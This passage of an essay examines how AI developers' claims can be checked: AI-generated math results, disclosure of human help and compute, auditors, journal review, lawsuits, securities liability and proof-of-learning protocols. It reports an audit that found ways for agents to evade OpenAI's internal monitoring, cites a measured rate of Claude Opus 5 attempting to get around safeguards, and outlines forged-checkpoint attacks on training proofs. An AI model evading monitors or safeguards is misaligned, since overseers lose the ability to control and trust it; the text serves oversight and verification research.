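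The Lean proof proves that one exotic sphere exists, while OpenAI's six papers include a proof that there are infinitely many. The lead paper reaches its counterexample by a different method from the Lean proof, using tools called lasagna modules that Kim Morrison and two colleagues had invented. Lean has not checked that argument, and Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, invites readers to use their own AIs to check it.

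Anthropic's finding about elliptic curves is even easier to check. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seeds", numbers that determine part of each curve, for a cryptographic standard adopted in 2000. It never explained where they came from, so some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best earlier theory, that an NSA employee had made them from a joke about a pay rise. An internal Claude model found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock.

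Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to confirm this. The program starts the generator with a time from 1997 or 1998, takes 20 bytes at a time, and rejects any that don't give a valid curve. Coincidence can't explain a match. Two years contain about $2^{26}$ seconds, and a 20-byte seed has $2^{160}$ possible values. Even with a million tries (about $2^{20}$) for every second, the chance of hitting a given seed by accident would be

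$$\frac{2^{26}\times2^{20}}{2^{160}}=2^{-114}$$

Valsorda also found that the procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard's designers published, and nobody knows why they skipped the rest.

### Human help, compute and failed attempts

The matching seeds don't show how much help Claude had, if any. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee posed the problem without mentioning the passphrase theory. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic with the solution, including Steve Weis, who had earlier investigated the seeds' history. These people may have supplied useful ideas, or only checked Claude's answer and written it up.

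Even slight human help makes a proof weaker evidence that a model can do research unaided, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test for AI. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". The newsletter describes this as a breach of the rules, which forbid human mathematical input.

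A more serious dispute followed OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations that describe how fluids move. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on it with a colleague. According to Scientific American, he alleges that rumours of their progress reached OpenAI, which then concentrated on "forcing", an often-ignored part of the problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied all allegations about the proof's origins. Checking the proof can't settle who is right, though dated prompts and internal messages held by OpenAI might.

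Cost is also hard to judge from successes alone. In August, OpenAI solved ten old problems with a version of Astra and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems in total, each success would have cost up to $20,000.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who drew on more than 600 replies from colleagues, asks for these details in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). For each result, the group wants the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When a company releases many results at once, the group also wants to know how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

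OpenAI followed part of this advice in October. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute for a result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much, the total was about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each published group. OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). But OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't check that statement for most of them.

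OpenAI approached some of the mathematicians about an external board, and they decided to form an independent group instead. They take no payment, and Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have accepted no limits on what they say in public apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". They publish their advice but can't make a company follow it. They asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined.

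### Who gets inside access

People with inside access differ in what they are allowed to see and what they are allowed to tell others. The table lists the usual terms, though individual agreements vary.

| Who | What they see | On what terms | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed | Mostly voluntary agreements with the developer | The developer, in its system card, and often the institute |
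| Private testers and auditors | A model or an internal system, sometimes with its private reasoning | A contract with confidentiality clauses | The tester, sometimes after the developer's review |
| Journal referees | The manuscript and written answers to questions | The journal's confidentiality rules | The journal |
| Opposing lawyers and their experts | Documents, testimony and sometimes training data | A court order | The court, for whatever it doesn't seal |
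| Investors | The securities filing | The law on securities | The company, which must file publicly |

Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Claude Opus 5 system card itself. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's ability to attack computer networks and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. A government institute can bring expertise and classified knowledge that few companies have, and it doesn't depend on sales to AI developers, though it usually needs their consent for early access. The institute's results are good evidence about the model it received, but they don't show how Anthropic trained it.

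Private testers sometimes learn more about training than the public does. Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the model's private reasoning and asked OpenAI to confirm facts about the model that METR couldn't observe. As a condition of this access, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers knew to consider what OpenAI might have removed.

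An audit examines a company's systems and records as well as its model. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described a test of the software OpenAI used to monitor AI agents inside the company. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, which nobody could have discovered by using OpenAI's products.

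The audit also shows why a figure from internal monitoring can understate the true rate. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safeguards or reach services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01 percent of the internal responses it monitored. This counts only the attempts the monitor caught. If the monitor missed four out of five, the true rate could be as high as 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. An auditor could estimate the share missed by planting known attempts and counting how many the monitor caught.

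Both kinds of tester work by invitation. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith without the developer's approval. Safe harbors would help people who test public products, but wouldn't give them access to a company's internal records. Employees can already see those records, so Bommasani and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee who knew only about an exaggerated benchmark score would probably have to rely on other laws.

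### What Nature's referees obtained

DeepSeek submitted its paper on R1 to *Nature* in February 2025, and the journal published it in September after eight experts had reviewed it. Unlike ordinary readers, the referees could ask DeepSeek questions and recommend against publication if the answers were poor.

Unlike the January report, the published version gives the settings for DeepSeek's RL runs, the number of questions in each subject, the chips and hours used, and a safety evaluation of the model. It also describes how DeepSeek tried to remove benchmark questions from the pre-training data. DeepSeek searched for matching ten-word strings and deleted about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledged that this method misses reworded questions.

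These details let outsiders check earlier estimates and attempts to rebuild the method. *Nature* also published the referees' comments and DeepSeek's replies, so readers can see which questions the referees asked.

The referees did not inspect the training data, rerun the training or see DeepSeek's invoices. If the company had given a false but plausible number of GPU-hours, the referees would have had little chance of noticing. Peer review is better at finding gaps in a description than at detecting false statements about records. Journals also have influence only over companies that want to publish in them, and only months after a release. R1 had been available for eight months when its paper came out.

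### Records that a court can demand

A court can order a company to hand over records that it would not show a journal. In September 2024, *The Hollywood Reporter* reported that representatives of authors suing OpenAI were allowed to inspect training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection, if they signed confidentiality agreements. This let the authors look for their own books, but the public learned almost nothing about the rest of the data.

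More evidence becomes public when a judge relies on it in a ruling. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic. He wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. His ruling is far stronger evidence than a company's own summary, because the authors' lawyers had the documents and a strong incentive to challenge Anthropic's account of them.

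Business Insider reported in May 2024 that, according to documents unsealed in another case, OpenAI had deleted Books1 and Books2, the two datasets that the GPT-3 paper barely describes, and the two employees who had collected them no longer worked there. The authors' lawyers believed that the datasets contained more than 100,000 published books, but a court can't make OpenAI produce data it no longer has.

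Lawsuits reveal information relevant to the dispute. A copyright case brought by authors may produce a detailed history of how a company obtained books but nothing about its RL tasks. Cases also often end early. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit brought by authors, so there was no trial where more evidence might have come out.

### Two figures about Claude's work

Anthropic has published two figures for how much of the company's work Claude does. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. It also estimated, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less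 than 1 percent in February.

Anthropic should be able to document the first figure fairly easily, because software companies record every change to their code and many tools mark the changes that an AI wrote. Someone with access to those records could repeat the count. The result would still depend on Anthropic's counting rules, such as whether a line counts as Claude's if an engineer rewrote half of it.

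The filing also puts the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Suppose that Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of it. The other 10 percent would be 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, which is hard to believe if people wrote it all by hand. For the amount of other code to stay at the 2024 level, Claude's share would have to be

$$1-\frac{1}{45}\approx97.8\%$$

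"Over 90 percent" is consistent with that. The remaining code may also include files that other programs generated. Either way, the amount of code is a poor measure of work done, because a model can write ten lines where an engineer would write two.

The 26 percent figure is closer to what people want to know, but it is much harder to check because deciding who led a piece of research takes judgement, and Anthropic used its own models as the judges. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than people do. A Claude model might similarly give Claude too much credit.

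A constant bias can't explain the rise, however. Suppose that the judge correctly recognises a share $s$ of the work that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with a share $u$ of the rest. If Claude really led a share $t$, the measured share is

$$ts+(1-t)u$$

The measured share was below 1 percent in February, when people led nearly all the work, so $u$ must have been below about 1 percent. If $u=0.01$ and $s=0.9$, the August figure of 26 percent implies that Claude actually led about 28 percent of the work.

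This reasoning fails if the errors grew. In February, there were few projects in which an engineer chose the direction and Claude did nearly everything else. By August, there were probably many more, and a judge could easily confuse them with projects that Claude led. Outside researchers could test this by rating a random sample of records themselves. With 200 records, the standard error would be about three percentage points. The researchers would need to see some confidential research, but not all of it.

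In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 system card that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Claude could lead some research without replacing researchers if people still choose the most important questions and catch its mistakes.

### What legal liability adds

A company that makes a false statement in a securities filing can face lawsuits from investors and penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rules are strictest for a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells new shares to the public. If the document misstates something important, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving intent to deceive. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to ask engineers where a number came from before it goes into the filing.

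False claims about AI can lead to criminal charges. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had told investors that AI completed purchases automatically, but prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that overseas workers made the purchases. A false claim that Claude wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code would be similar, and former employees could testify about it.

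Liability makes a company less likely to invent a number, but nobody necessarily checks the number in advance. An auditor's opinion on a company's financial statements normally doesn't cover a figure such as the share of code that an AI wrote. SEC staff can ask questions about a filing, but they don't count the code themselves. The law also can't make a vague term precise. If Anthropic counted code in a reasonable way and described it accurately, the statement would be true even if most readers took it to mean that Claude did 90 percent of the engineering.

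Investors can also sue over false statements that a company makes outside its filings, which narrows the difference between the filing and the blog post. They usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. An estimate that Anthropic honestly labels as its models' ratings would be hard to attack in this way, even if the ratings turned out to be far too high, because being wrong about an estimate isn't fraud.

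### Recomputing part of a training run

Technical proofs of training aim to reduce the need for trust in a company's records. The basic idea is that a developer records the run in a way that it can't change later, and a verifier repeats randomly chosen parts. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed an early version in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended it to claims about data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A protocol of this kind has five steps:

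1. The developer computes a hash of the training data, its order, the code and the random seed that sets the model's starting parameters. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer gives the hashes to the verifier, which commits it to these files without revealing them.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model and its optimiser, and sends the verifier a hash of each one.
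3. After training, the verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each one, the developer hands over the first checkpoint and the data for that segment. The verifier checks them against the hashes, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
5. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model that the developer released.

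If the developer falsified $d$ of $n$ segments and the verifier repeats $m$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-\binom{n-d}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}$$

For a run with 1,000 segments, this gives:

| Falsified segments | Chance of detection with 30 checks | Chance of detection with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 1 | 3% | 30% |

A few checks are enough to catch a developer that lied about a tenth of its training, but they would probably miss secret distillation, which can involve much less data. If Microsoft AI had divided the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1 into 1,000 segments, each would contain 30 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples totaling an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, which would fit into a quarter of one segment.

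The checks would require considerable but not unreasonable resources. Rerunning one segment of Microsoft's three-week run would take about half an hour on the same number of chips, so thirty checks would take about 15 hours, or 3 percent of the original computing. Storing the checkpoints would be harder. With a common optimiser, a checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per parameter, which is 13.5 terabytes for a model with 962 billion parameters. A thousand checkpoints would fill about 13,500 terabytes.

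### Attacks and distance from the frontier

Most attacks exploit the comparison in step four. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest verifier rarely gets the same parameters and has to allow a small tolerance. Suppose someone has stolen a finished model whose parameters are a distance of 100 from a random starting point, and the tolerance is 0.1. The thief can invent 2,000 checkpoints on a straight line from the starting point to the stolen model, each 0.05 from the next, and claim to have trained with tiny updates. When the verifier repeats a segment, the parameters barely move, so the result is within the tolerance of the next invented checkpoint.

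In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues created data that made invented checkpoints look like the product of real training. Fang and colleagues described attacks that needed less computation in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with an extra test. A model is usually a little better at predicting text it has just trained on than it will be later, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data supposedly used just before it. In their experiments, their checks caught all attacks known at the time.

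A verifier that could repeat the training exactly would not need to allow any tolerance for differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh repeated training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by computing at higher precision and recording how the trainer rounded borderline numbers. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, about 1/8,000 as many as Microsoft's. Microsoft AI's pre-training is already exactly repeatable, so a verifier with a very similar cluster could demand an exact match. Few organisations have such a cluster, and a verifier that borrowed Microsoft's would have to make sure that the machines were really doing the calculation.

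The verifier would also see Microsoft's parameters and some of its training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents such a system, called Kaizen. Checking a proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing one took 15 minutes for a single training step on 16 images, for an image model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of active parameters, one equally small step of MAI-Thinking-1 would take about 36 days.

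Reinforcement learning would need further checks. The verifier could repeat the updates from saved rollouts, but would also have to confirm that the right version of the model generated each rollout and that the grader gave the recorded score. An agent's rollout may depend on websites or simulated services that have since changed. The developer would have to save every response from these sources, and the verifier would have to trust the developer to have saved them honestly.
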